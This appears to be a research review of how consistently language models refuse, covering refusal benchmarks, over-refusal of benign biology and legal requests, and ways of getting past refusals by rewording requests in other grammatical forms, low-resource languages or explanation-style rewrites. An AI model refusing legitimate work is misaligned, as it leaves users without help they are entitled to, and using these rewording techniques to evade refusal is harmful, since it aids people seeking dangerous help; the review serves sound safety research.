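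The main measure was log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the fitted formula gave to what the model did. Lower scores are better. Giving every response a 67% chance of being a pass, regardless of the model or request, would score about 0.63.

| Version of the formula | Number of traits | Log-loss on hidden responses |
|---|---|---|
| Same discrimination for every request | 1 | 0.330 |
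| Discrimination varies | 1 | 0.470 |
| Discrimination varies, with a minimum pass probability for each request | 1 | 0.322 |
| Every request depends on every trait | 2 to 10 | 0.282 to 0.287 |
| Direct, contextual and copyright requests | 3 | 0.258 |
| Seven harm domains | 7 | 0.255 |

The figure of 0.470 is suspicious because the fitting procedure probably failed to find a good solution. The version with equal discrimination is a special case of the version with varying discrimination, so the more flexible version should fit the training responses at least as well. Instead, its score on AIC, which measures fit to the training responses and adds a penalty for extra parameters, was about 8,600 points worse, and the penalty accounts for only about 800 of those points.

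Stewart and colleagues sensibly use the best one-trait result, a log-loss of 0.322, for their main comparison. The three-trait version had a lower log-loss in all five splits, by 0.064 on average. The best one-trait version typically gave the actual outcome a probability of about 72%, and the three-trait version about 77%. The gap is similar when every request has the same discrimination (0.330 for one trait and 0.263 for three). A single trait therefore doesn't fully explain these results, even after allowing for unequal difficulty.

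The number of traits is much less clear. Log-loss hardly changed between two and ten traits when every request could depend on all of them. The audit also doesn't show that harm categories are the natural way to divide requests. Seven traits based on subject predicted only slightly better than three based mostly on the request's form, and they needed 1,363 fitted quantities instead of 1,039. Stewart and colleagues didn't fit a version that sorts requests by both subject and form, which might have separated the two effects.

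### Related traits, with copyright apart

The estimated traits were substantially correlated. The traits for direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.785. In the seven-trait version, correlations between domains other than copyright were often between about 0.65 and 0.85, while copyright correlated with the other domains at only 0.34 to 0.64.

Copyright probably stands apart because these items don't mainly measure refusal. A model can reproduce a song or a chapter only if it memorised the text in training, so a model that didn't may pass without refusing anything. Stewart and colleagues make this point themselves. It weakens the case for several refusal dispositions, because the second trait may reflect memorisation rather than a second kind of refusal.

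They therefore repeated the comparison without the copyright items, using either one trait for both direct and contextual requests or a separate trait for each. The log-loss was 0.293 with one trait and 0.278 with two. Two traits predicted better in all five splits, but the gain was tiny, with the typical probability assigned to the actual outcome rising from about 75% to 76%.

There are also reasons not to rely on such a small gain. The one-trait version in this comparison is the kind that fitted so badly on the full set. It didn't fit that badly here, but a milder case of the same problem could account for much of the difference. The five splits also reuse the same 81 models, so their agreement doesn't show that other models would give the same result. Stewart and colleagues reasonably conclude that some structure remains but that this doesn't establish two distinct traits.

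The correlation between the traits measured by direct and contextual requests is high, at 0.785, which means that they share about 62% of their variance. But if both kinds of request measured the same trait, the correlation would be close to 1. Similarly, a single trait, together with the difficulty of each request, reduces log-loss from 0.63 to 0.32, and adding the extra traits reduces it only a little further, to 0.26. These results are roughly what one would expect if models had one disposition with several tracks, some more closely related than others.

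However, some of the correlation may only reflect how carefully each company trains its models. The 48 closed models in the audit, which people can use only through the developer's service, passed 77.6% of the items on average, compared with 50.7% for the 33 models with downloadable weights.

Suppose the closed group is stronger on two categories by two standard deviations each, and that within each group a model's strength in one category is unrelated to its strength in the other. Across all 81 models, the two categories would still correlate at about 0.49. Some of the real correlations are much higher, so a gap of this size would not fully account for them. But the companies' general diligence may well explain much of the correlations, which makes them weaker evidence that the categories share anything inside a model.

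### Do developers have different profiles?

If refusal were a single trait, two models with the same overall tendency to refuse should be equally likely to pass any particular test item, even if different companies made them. When they aren't, psychometricians call it "differential item functioning". They test for it, for example, to find exam questions that boys and girls of equal ability answer differently.

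Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. They sorted the models into three bands by estimated trait level and looked within each band for items that one company's models passed more often. They set the threshold for these differences by simulating 5,000 tables of results in which the company had no effect. When they matched models on one overall trait, 13 of the 398 items exceeded the threshold, but only one did when they matched models separately on direct, contextual and copyright requests.

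This is what would happen if the companies had different strengths. Two models could each pass 70% of the test, one because it does well on direct requests and the other because it does well on contextual ones. Matching them on the total would make the direct items look biased towards the first model, but this apparent bias would disappear if they were matched on direct requests alone. Cybercrime was a partial exception, because two items still showed a difference between the companies when Stewart and colleagues matched models within each domain.

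The drop from 13 items to one is weaker evidence than it seems. The narrower trait levels come from the same items they help to test, so they can hide a real difference between the companies, as Stewart and colleagues acknowledge. With only 32 models in three bands, the comparison would also miss many modest differences, and it wouldn't detect general laxity at all. Closed and downloadable models, for example, differed greatly in average score, yet no item exceeded the threshold when they were compared.

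The audit has other limits, most of which Stewart and colleagues list. It covers the 81 models with complete results on HELM, many of which share a developer and a training pipeline. Two language models judged all the replies, and the analysis wasn't repeated with HarmBench's original classifier. The strict threshold treats a slightly imperfect reply the same as a disastrous one. A reply passes if the judges consider it safe, so the pass rate measures how often models withhold harmful help better than how often they decline. The pool includes GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview but nothing from 2026, and newer models may behave more uniformly or less so.

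### Unevenness within biology

Even a single harm category may cover several different patterns of refusal. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 requests for help with computational protein design. The requests come in 47 sets of three, with the same task applied to different targets. One set asks for a protein that binds to a human protein (benign research), a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium (borderline) or a bacterial toxin (dual-use, meaning the work could serve both legitimate and harmful ends).

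On identical biology prompts, the share of replies that refused or deflected the request ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6. This spread shows that some models refuse dangerous biology requests and others don't. Differences in a single trait could produce a spread this wide, so it doesn't show that biology involves several dispositions. Kimi's high rate doesn't show good judgement, because it refused 91.5% of the benign requests and 95.3% of the dual-use ones.

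The differences between tasks are more informative. Among benign requests, which involve human proteins with no known security concern, Anthropic's four models together refused 10.1% of those about predicting a protein's structure and 83.6% of those about designing enzymes. Weidener and colleagues had ranked the eight kinds of task in advance by how directly someone could use the output, and refusals mostly rose with that ranking. (They report a rank correlation of 0.976, but the rates in their table give about 0.88.) Anthropic's models also refused every borderline request in seven of the eight kinds of task, but only 35% of those that asked for code to analyse biological data.

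Unequal difficulty could explain all of this, since enzyme design requests may be easy to refuse and coding requests hard. But it would not by itself explain why GPT-5.5 was stricter than three Claude models on coding and more lenient on protein structure. GPT-5.5 refused 97% of the coding requests and 57% of those about structure. Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 refused only 47–48% of the coding requests but at least two-thirds of those about structure, since they refused every borderline and dual-use request of that kind. Each task had only 15 prompts, with five attempts at each, but the gap on coding is too large to dismiss easily as chance.

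A second crossover is more striking but less well supported. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 requests with an openly harmful purpose, which any well-trained model should refuse.

| | Openly harmful requests refused | Dual-use requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 96.0% | 17.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 10.7% | 42.1% |

These figures suggest that recognising an obviously dangerous request and being cautious about dangerous material are different abilities, but the two columns are hard to compare because they were scored differently. Three language models assessed the dual-use replies, while a program checked the first 600 characters of the replies to openly harmful requests for refusal phrases. GPT-5.4 Mini often deflected dual-use requests without flatly refusing them. If it did the same with openly harmful requests, the program would have missed many of those refusals.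 The program agreed with the language models on 97.3% of a sample of 150 replies, but that sample didn't come from the openly harmful set.

Weidener and colleagues found that DeepSeek R1's pattern of refusals across prompts correlated negatively with those of all four Anthropic models, and they describe the two patterns as "irreconcilable refusal logics". This seems overstated, because their table shows that R1 refused in only about two of 705 replies (0.3%). R1's pattern must depend largely on something else, most likely the empty or off-topic replies that their methods section counts along with refusals.

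Most of the 141 requests could also come from a legitimate researcher, so this benchmark measures excessive caution at least as much as the refusal of harm. Still, it shows that a developer can't safely treat biology as a single trigger for refusal. A model's overall refusal rate on these prompts is a poor predictor of how it will respond to a particular kind of task.

### Safeguards for chosen categories

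A company can also make its product stricter about one category, such as biology, by adding a filter without changing the model. Suppose a model refuses 60% of harmful requests in every category, and the filter independently blocks 90% of harmful biology requests. The product then refuses 96% of harmful biology requests (1 − 0.4 × 0.1) and 60% of those in other categories. Someone who tested the product might conclude that the model was more disposed to refuse biology requests, even though it refuses all categories at the same rate.

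Zhang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 refused biology requests outright far more often than requests on other topics. They attributed this to a constitutional classifier, a separate filter focused on biological risks that Anthropic had deployed with Opus 4. Sonnet 4, released at the same time, often answered biology requests that Opus 4 refused. A harmless request for a study plan in synthetic biology also triggered the filter. The comparison is imperfect because Opus and Sonnet differ in more than their safeguards, and the scenarios were ones on which models tended to disagree.

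Filters may also explain much of what Weidener and colleagues found. After adjusting for task and risk level, they found that the odds of refusal were about 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others. The estimate is imprecise (95% interval about 6 to 78) because the study included only four Anthropic models. In the test with openly harmful requests, every Anthropic refusal was a notice that the service had filtered the content. On the main set, 99.8% of Anthropic's refusals cited safety policy. Weidener and colleagues conclude that they measured Anthropic's whole service, including any filters, and can't say how much of the effect comes from the model.

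They also tried four other system prompts on some of the requests. The refusal rates of two Anthropic models changed by at most 6.7 percentage points, while those of three other companies' models changed by 26.7 to 86.7 points. The small changes in the Anthropic models are consistent with a filter that works regardless of the model's instructions, although a very firmly trained model could behave the same way.

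Testers can sometimes tell from the reply whether a filter or the model refused. *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both text and images, counts a refusal as system-level if the service returns an error or nothing, and as model-level if the model declines in words. *UniSAFE* found no sign of working safety filters in the open-source models it tested. Li and colleagues set aside the 2% of cases in which an error message showed that a filter had blocked the request.

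Other studies mix the two kinds of refusal. The HELM audit counts two of IBM's Granite models twice, once alone and once with IBM's Guardian safety model. Two such cases among 81 will hardly change the result. But if many companies filtered only biology requests, the correlation between biology and the other categories would fall, even if the underlying models stayed the same.

Separating the two requires running the same requests with the filter off. Anyone can do this with a downloadable model, but a closed one requires the developer's cooperation. Without such a test, a change in refusals is hard to interpret even within one line of models. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the refusal rate on the benign protein requests rose from 33.3% to 76.6%, while the rate on dual-use requests stayed at 100%. Anthropic may have trained the new model to be more cautious about biology, or only tightened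 a filter.

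## Does the wording of a request change whether it is refused?

In the HELM audit, three traits based mostly on how a request was presented predicted models' responses almost as well as seven traits based on its subject. Dividing refusal by how requests are presented may therefore work as well as dividing it by type of harm.

The argument for dividing the disposition to refuse by form starts from a case where a model refuses a request in one form and answers the same request in another. The possible harm is the same both times, so harm alone can't trigger the refusal, and an accurate description of the trigger has to mention the form. "If the request is harmful, the model refuses" might become "if the request is harmful and is phrased as a plain English command, the model refuses", with further conditionals for other forms.

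This argument assumes that the rewording leaves the request itself unchanged, and that the difference is too large to be chance.

### One request in eight grammatical forms

A 2024 study found that changing the tense of a harmful request could be enough to make models answer it. Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) tested grammar more broadly in *Mood Matters*. They took 100 harmful commands and used a language model to rewrite each one in seven other grammatical forms, which changed the mood, tense or voice, or turned verbs into nouns. They tried each of the eight versions ten times on each of 16 open-weight models from eight families. A request counted as answered if the model gave harmful help in at least one of the ten attempts.

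Every model answered more of the harmful requests in at least one rewritten form than when they were phrased as commands. For the worst form, the share answered rose by 15 percentage points in the most consistent model and by 71 in the least consistent. Larger models were not reliably more consistent, since the larger model had the bigger gap in three of the eight families.

Klerings and colleagues checked a sample of the rewrites by hand, but the rewrites may still have changed more than grammar. A change of mood or tense can affect what a reader infers about the requester's purpose.

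### What the headline figures inflate

Counting the best of ten attempts makes small differences look large. If a model answers a request with probability p on each attempt, the chance that it answers at least once in ten is:

1 − (1 − p)^10

If a request gets past refusal 1% of the time in one form and 10% in another, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is about 10% for the first form and 65% for the second. A difference of 9 points on a single attempt becomes about 56 points over ten. This measure is reasonable for a developer worried about someone who keeps trying, but it greatly overstates how differently the model usually responds to the two forms.

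Reporting only the worst of seven forms inflates the figures further, because one form would come out highest by luck even if all seven had the same true rate. Luck can't be the main explanation here, since the same form was the worst in all 16 models. To estimate the uncertainty, Klerings and colleagues also redrew the prompts at random thousands of times, picking the worst form again each time, and the rise held up in every model. The result for the worst form is still a poor guide to the effect of a typical rewording.

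Their results for Gemma-2 2B, a small model they studied in detail, depend on the number of attempts and on whether the worst form or the average is reported. Over ten attempts, the worst form raised harmful compliance by 60 percentage points. When the model gave a single answer, always choosing the most likely next word, the rise was 24 points. In that single-answer test, the model answered none of the 100 commands and between 2 and 24 of the requests in each of the other forms, with an average of 14, so it still refused about 86% of the reworded requests.

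The judge, an automatic classifier, probably made the absolute compliance rates slightly too low. Its labels differed from human labels on 10 of 120 replies, and in nine of those it labeled the reply a refusal when the human label was compliance.

None of the 16 models is a frontier model, and the largest has 70 billion parameters. All the prompts were in English. The study therefore shows that refusal training can produce this weakness and that it is common among open models up to this size, but it does not show how large the weakness is in the newest products.

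### Grammar inside the model

The models may have failed to detect the harm in the reworded requests, or detected it without refusing. To find out which, Klerings and colleagues trained a probe to separate harmful commands from similar harmless ones, then tested it on the other seven forms. Its accuracy was around 70% on every form, while the rate of harmful compliance varied widely.

They conclude that the model still recognizes harm and that something else must prevent the refusal. The first claim is too strong, because the probe is only 70% accurate, where guessing would give 50%, and it may miss differences that affect the model's behavior. Still, the result makes it unlikely that rewording simply erases information about harm from the model's activations.

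To look for this other factor, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into thousands of directions, called features, only a few of which are active on any given text. They searched Gemma-2 2B for features that would raise its tendency to refuse and were also more active on commands. An automatic labelling tool had described one of these as a feature for commands. When they strengthened it, the model refused all 97 of the reworded harmful requests that it had previously answered. When they strengthened randomly chosen features by the same amount, it refused in only 18% of cases.

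This result overstates the role of grammar. Klerings and colleagues selected the feature because it raised refusal, and they chose a steering strength that pushed the model's refusal signal past its usual level. The effect on harmless requests suggests that this strength was too high. When harmless requests that looked harmful were phrased as commands, the model refused 25% of them. After steering, it refused between 57% and 68% of the same requests in the other forms, so the steering must have done more than make them look like commands.

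The reverse experiment is less open to this objection. Weakening the feature on the 100 harmful commands, all of which the model had refused, made it comply with 23, though only 8 of the replies contained anything harmful. Similar experiments on two larger models gave 23% and 3%. Grammar therefore seems to contribute to the decision, but most refusals persist when the feature is weakened.

Klerings and colleagues describe refusal as a "soft AND-gate", meaning that it depends on both whether a request is harmful and whether it is phrased as a command. Phrasing a request as a command is not enough to cause refusal, since three models refused almost none of 60 everyday requests phrased that way. But the paper's figures conflict with its further claim that the right syntax is necessary for refusal, because Gemma refused at least 76% of the harmful requests in each of the other forms.

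### Training on more varied requests

One possible cause is that models see far more commands than questions in post-training. In three open post-training datasets, between 59% and 87% of prompts ended in a command, depending on the dataset and training stage. This can't fully explain the effect, because two of the datasets had a more even mix of forms among their safety examples, and models trained on them were still sensitive to the form of a request.

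Klerings and colleagues tested the explanation by training three versions of the same pretrained 8-billion-parameter model. The first was trained with no safety examples, the second with safety examples phrased only as commands, and the third with the same kind of examples in a mixture of forms. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each version answered at least once in ten attempts.

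| Safety examples in training | Commands | Other seven forms, average | Other seven forms, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 70% | 27–90% |
| Commands only | 0% | 47% | 5–85% |
| Mixed forms | 23% | 10% | 7–13% |

The mixture cut harmful compliance on the worst form from 85% to 8%, but raised it on commands from 0% to 23%, making commands the new worst case. Klerings and colleagues suggest that compliance with commands rose because the model saw fewer safety examples phrased as commands, while most of its other training examples were still commands it was meant to obey.

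The skew in safety examples can widen the gap between commands and other forms of request, but it didn't create all of it. The model in the first row, trained without any safety examples, already answered far fewer harmful commands than harmful requests in most other forms, so some of the sensitivity to grammar was there before anyone trained the model to refuse.

General abilities, such as mathematics and following instructions, hardly changed between the two versions with safety examples. The comparison didn't include over-refusal, so part of the improvement could come from the model refusing more requests in general.

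### The effect of a single word

Changing a single word can also affect how often models refuse. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) added one alarming word, unrelated to the request, to harmful prompts, which raised the rate of explicit refusal by 10 to 49 percentage points across eight models. In a second experiment, they took harmless prompts that the models wrongly refused and replaced one word with a synonym not associated with harm. The refusal rate fell by 3 to 28 points, while replacing an unimportant word changed it by at most 2.

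The synonym experiment is better evidence than the one with an added word, because a synonym changes the wording without changing the request. An added word may change both. In a related test on one model, the model treated the extra word as part of what the user wanted in 98.6% of its refusals.

By contrast, *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) reports that alarming words made little difference. One small model refused every harmful request in the test with or without them, and a second refused only 7 percentage points fewer without them. This is compatible with the result from Zhang and colleagues if wording matters most for borderline requests. In the item response formula, lowering a × (θ − b) by 1 reduces a 50% chance of refusal to 27%, but a 99% chance only to 97%. Zhang and colleagues mostly used prompts that the models refused some of the time, so a change in wording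 could noticeably change the refusal rate. A standard test full of flagrant requests would miss most of the effect.

### The same request in another language

Translation changes the wording more drastically but, in principle, keeps the meaning the same. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, gave three open models the same harmful and harmless prompts in 23 languages, grouped by how much web text is available in each. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages such as English and Japanese, 78.9% in a middle group and 43.9% in low-resource languages. They refused only 9.8% of harmless requests in the low-resource group. The drop in refusals of harmful requests varied widely between models, from 94.5% to 70.3% in one and from 85.6% to 28.8% in another.

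The apparent inconsistency is even greater in *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026), which gave ten models 500 prompts in each of 12 South Asian languages and used a language model to label every reply as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. Only 12.8% of prompts received the same label in all 12 languages. That is a very demanding standard. If each reply independently had an 84% chance of getting the prompt's usual label, all 12 would match only about 12% of the time. The labelling model's mistakes also lower the figure, and its agreement with human annotators was moderate (a kappa of 0.64). A mismatch also isn't always a safety failure, because a model that refuses a harmful request in Hindi and gives a safe answer in Tamil has withheld harmful help both times.

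Some models in *IndicSafe* also refused harmless prompts more often in certain languages, so changing the language can make a model too strict as well as too lax.

### Refusing and failing to understand

A model that doesn't understand a harmful request may give a useless answer. This looks like safety if testers count harmful answers, but like a failure to refuse if they count refusals.

In *TukaBench*, Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) addressed this by adding a third label, deflection, for replies that neither help nor refuse. They tested models on harmful prompts in English and seven African languages, and had a judge mark each reply as a harmful answer, a refusal or a deflection. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for English and the second is the average for the African languages.

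| Model | Harmful answers | Refusals | Deflections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 40% → 38% | 56% → 18% | 4% → 44% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14% → 33% | 81% → 43% | 5% → 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2% → 2% | 76% → 54% | 22% → 44% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6% → 9% | 91% → 83% | 4% → 8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 18% → 12% | 79% → 78% | 3% → 10% |

The refusal rates of GPT-3.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both fell by about 38 points. GPT-3.5 deflected instead, and its rate of harmful answers hardly changed. Claude Haiku gave harmful answers in about half of the cases it no longer refused. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3, which are newer than most of the models in the grammar study, changed much less, so a large drop in refusals isn't inevitable.

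Deflection is an imperfect measure of incomprehension. Gemini 3.1 Pro deflected 22% of the English prompts, which it surely understood, so it may often avoid a harmful request without explicitly refusing. Akinode and colleagues also found that their judge agreed less with native speakers in lower-resource languages, where it matters most whether a model is avoiding a request or failing to understand it.

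Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, measured comprehension directly by asking models to summarise in English the goal of each harmful request. Four small models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, recovered 99.2% of the goals when the request was in English, but only 10.0% to 48.4% in four lower-resource languages.

The same study looked at the answers models gave after fetching a web page relevant to the request. In the small models, the share of harmful answers fell from 64.3% in English to 52.7% in the lower-resource languages. Refusals stayed near 25% while unusable answers rose from 8.2% to 22.0%, so the drop in harmful answers doesn't suggest that the models became more cautious. Nawal and colleagues also set aside copyright requests and split the rest by whether the models understood them. The share of harmful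 answers stayed roughly level on requests the models understood (67.9% in English and 71.0% in the other languages) and fell on those they didn't (63.8% to 53.7%).

In four closed models, which understood far more, harmful answers instead rose from 46.5% to 60.7%. An automated judge sorted the replies into refusals and failures without human checks, so the exact shares are uncertain. The overall pattern is still a good reason to distrust a low rate of harmful answers from a model that hasn't shown it can understand the requests. Aziz and colleagues counted refusals, so some of the 56% of low-resource requests that their models didn't refuse probably got useless answers.

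### Many dispositions, or one that is sometimes masked?

When a model refuses a command but answers the same request in another form or language, the new wording may be blocking a general disposition to refuse, or the disposition may never have covered that version of the request. The first explanation is more likely if the model still represents the request as harmful and refuses again once whatever was blocking the refusal is removed.

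There is some evidence that a model can fail to refuse harmful requests in some languages even though it still distinguishes them from harmless ones. Aziz and colleagues found a direction that separated harmful from harmless requests in high-resource languages and did so fairly well in low-resource ones too. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request had at least an 85% chance of scoring higher on this direction than a randomly chosen harmless one. But both kinds of request scored lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. Suppose harmful requests in English average 10, harmless ones average 2, and the model refuses anything above 6. If the averages in another language are 5 and −1, the two kinds are still easy to tell apart, but the model answers the typical harmful request.

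*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) reports that a model had a nearly identical internal direction for harm in English and five Indian languages, even though it refused unevenly across them. However, *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) reports that the internal separation between harmful and harmless requests faded in the lowest-resource of 18 languages.

A harmful request in a low-resource language is more like a blow too light to break a glass. A packed glass receives a full blow, so "mask" is not quite the right word for a shift in scores. On that reading, there is one disposition with one threshold, and the translated request falls short of it. Aziz and colleagues tried to correct for the shift by using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each language to set a new cut-off, then strengthening the harm direction on requests above the cut-off and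 removing it from the rest. In the low-resource languages, this widened the average gap between harmful and harmless refusal rates from about 34 points to 54.5. Some harmful requests still got answers after the correction, so a weak signal can't be the only cause.

The grammar experiments give more support to the view that refusal involves several dispositions. Klerings and colleagues trained separate models from the same starting point rather than repairing a finished one, so their results show how far refusal spreads from one grammatical form to others, not that more varied training uncovered a hidden disposition. Safety examples phrased only as commands reduced harmful compliance on commands from 38% to none. They also reduced it on the other seven forms, from 70% to 47% on average, although one of those forms improved by only 5 points. There should have been no spread if the forms involved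 entirely separate dispositions, but the remaining gap between commands and the other forms should have been much smaller if harm alone triggered refusal.

Of the two versions trained with safety examples, the one trained only on commands is also stricter on commands, while the one trained on mixed forms is stricter on six of the other seven forms. If the models differed in only one trait, unequal difficulty among the forms couldn't produce that pattern. So at least in this model, developers can strengthen refusal of requests in one form while weakening it in another, even though the forms have something in common. We would expect this if refusal were one disposition with several tracks, though the evidence comes from a single small model, with 8 billion parameters, and 100 test requests.

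It is also unclear whether the repair works on forms left out of training, because the mixed training examples used the same eight forms as the test. Leaving one form out of training and then testing the model on it would show whether varied examples teach the model to ignore grammar or only to refuse the forms it was trained on.

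## Do refusals follow what the requester intends?

Rewording a request can change what a reader infers about the requester, which may be one reason a model refuses one wording and answers another. Developers have often explained refusal in terms of intent. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's older safety training as teaching a model to comply fully or refuse outright, depending on the user's intent.

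"Intent" can mean at least four things here. The actual purpose is what the person means to do with the answer. The stated purpose is what the person says about it, which may be a lie. The inferred purpose is what a sensible reader would conclude from the whole message, including anything the person didn't mean to reveal. People also use "intent" to mean the use that the requested text would serve, which isn't in anyone's mind. For example, instructions for opening a lock work equally well for burglars and locksmiths.

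| Request | Actual purpose | Stated purpose | Inferred purpose | Use of the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A burglar says he is locked out of his flat and asks how to open the lock. | Burglary | Getting home | Probably getting home | Opening locks |
| A novelist asks how a burglar would open the lock, without mentioning the novel. | Fiction | None | Unclear | Opening locks |
| A burglar asks why cheap locks are so easy to open. | Burglary | None | Curiosity | Understanding locks |

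### Can a model respond to intent at all?

There is a simple argument that it can't. If two people send the same message in the same context, the model is equally likely to refuse both of them, whatever they intend:

P(refuse | input, actual purpose) = P(refuse | input)

Here "input" means everything the model receives, including the system prompt, the earlier conversation and any details about the user's account. The model has no access to the requester's actual purpose, so its apparent disposition to refuse people who mean harm is a disposition to refuse messages with certain cues about intent. Anyone who counts dispositions by their triggers should therefore count kinds of cue.

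This argument would also rule out a disposition to refuse harmful requests, because a model can judge harmfulness only from the words of a request. A better rule is to name a disposition after whatever it reliably tracks. An old-fashioned thermostat switches the heating on when a strip of metal bends, but people say that it responds to temperature because the bending reliably follows the temperature. A shopkeeper who won't sell a knife to someone who seems to be planning a stabbing also relies only on cues. By this rule, intent can be the trigger for refusals, provided that they follow it through many different cues.

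Researchers can test whether refusals follow intent by varying a request's intent and its suspicious cues separately. Suppose one burglar asks how to get through a neighbour's lock before she is back on Sunday, and another writes that the flat downstairs is empty this week and he wants what is in it. The intent is the same but the cues differ, so a model that tracks intent should refuse both. Now suppose someone writes that the neighbour is away until Sunday, that he promised to feed her cat, and that he has locked her key inside. This request shares the first burglar's cues (an absent neighbour, a deadline, a locked door), but its purpose is innocent. A model that tracks intent should be more likely to help, while one that reacts to the cues should refuse again. The text has to contain some evidence of intent, because no model can distinguish a burglar from a friend who sends the same message.

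### Stating a good or bad purpose

The simplest experiment keeps the question fixed and changes the motive. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to generate neutral questions, each with a benign and a malicious motive. The study kept 45 questions for which at least five of six human annotators read the motives as intended. For example, the person asking for classic jokes is either a humorist compiling a coffee-table book or someone looking for jokes to use against particular groups.

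Nine models received each question three times, with no stated motive, with a benign motive and with a malicious one. They often answered fully when the motive was benign and switched to some form of refusal when it was malicious. On 440 other questions that look harmful, they refused more to begin with, but their responses still changed with the motive. The nine models date from 2025 or earlier, but Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview fits the pattern too, since it was far stricter with openly harmful biology requests than with dual-use ones.

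Models respond to a stated purpose, but this doesn't show that they track intent. The malicious requesters in this study state their motives, which a real wrongdoer can leave out. A model that merely reacted to alarming phrases would probably produce much the same results.

Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, found that a lawful purpose often made refusals more common, although one would expect it to make them rarer. They tested four small open-weight models of the kind a law office might run on its own computers to keep case files private. The prompts were 1,000 harmless requests that sound harmful, 200 on each of five topics such as violence and illegal acts. Some began with a statement that the user was a defence lawyer. Others began with a statement that the user was legal counsel at a national supreme court, which the researchers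 adapted from prompts in use at such a court.

In English, both openings significantly raised refusals in three of the four models. The fourth, Qwen 3, refused 21 of the 1,000 prompts without an opening and not significantly more with one. Across the study, Kucherenko and colleagues report increases of 2 to 20 times the rate without an opening. They repeated the test in French and German with the supreme-court opening, and also asked the models to extract key information from 1,652 paragraphs of real Swiss criminal judgments. Each cell below gives the refusal rate without the opening, then with it. Rates for the prompts are averages over the five topics.

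| Model | French prompts | German prompts | Court paragraphs in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.8% → 46.4% | 16.4% → 52.4% | 18.8% → 69.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 6.4% → 12.6% | 4.4% → 7.6% | 0.5% → 0.1% |
| Apertus 8B | 1.6% → 25.0% | 2.0% → 3.8% | 1.4% → 3.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.0% → 0.4% | 0.0% → 0.6% | 0.2% → 0.2% |

A model can have good reason to distrust a reassuring claim. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 people who ask how to open a lock are burglars, and that 8 of those 10 say they are locked out, as do 300 of the other 990. Then 8 of the 308 people who make the claim are burglars. That is 2.6%, compared with 1% of everyone who asks, so the claim makes it more likely that the requester is a burglar.

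This kind of reasoning doesn't explain the legal results well. Apertus became far stricter in French and barely changed in German, although the claim is equally credible in both languages. In English, Gemma and Apertus refused more often after the polite legal openings than after one that told them to ignore their usual restrictions, even though that instruction is a much clearer sign of bad intent. The prompts were also harmless, so answering them would have been safe even if the claim was false. More likely, the openings themselves act as cues to refuse. Kucherenko and colleagues suggest that the prompts were already close to the boundary for refusal and that the opening pushed them over it. They didn't test an irrelevant opening, such as a claim to be a gardener, so some of the effect may come from any statement about oneself. However, they cite a study of cybersecurity requests in which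 explicit authorisation also led to more refusals.

Some cues affect refusal without revealing anything about the requester. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) asked 16 open-weight models to classify texts as a certain kind of person would, for example by saying how offensive a Black person or an atheist would find a comment. The persona only told the model whose judgement to imagine, so it gave no information about what the user intended. Yet across tasks and models, refusal rates ranged from 4.2% for an able-bodied person to 14.7% for a Black person. The rate for a white person was the second highest, at 12.3%, so mentioning race at all may have mattered more than which race was mentioned.

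The choice of model mattered most, followed by the task and then the persona. Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the requests to rate offensiveness, while the much newer Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.1%. Many of these refusals probably weren't about harm, because the study counted it as a refusal when a model said it had no personal opinions. A test that identified refusals by stock phrases would count them all too.

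### Asking for an explanation instead

Changing what the requester asks for can affect refusal far more than changing who is asking. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, gave six current models 7,664 prompts from public test sets. He set aside the plainly harmful prompts, retried each remaining refused prompt four times on the same model, and kept those that the model refused on only some attempts. This produced 400 model-prompt pairs. In 324 of them, two classifying models both classified a full answer as one that would provide something usable, such as a procedure, a script or a template.

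For 265 of these pairs, a language model produced a satisfactory rewrite that asked for an explanation of the same topic. Jordan put each rewrite to the same model four times, and in 263 cases the two judges never agreed that the model had refused. One of the two exceptions was a request that the provider's filter blocked. If any disagreement between the judges counts as a refusal, the number falls to 257. Jordan estimates that the original prompt would have got four answers in a row by luck in only about 29 of the 265 cases.

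In a separate test on Claude Haiku 4.5, Jordan changed only who would benefit from the answer. The model refused 74.8% of the requests that would help other people and 76.5% of those that would help the user. This 1.7-point difference is much smaller than the effect of the rewrites. However, with 88 pairs the test could have missed a difference of several points, and a selfish purpose isn't the same as a malicious one.

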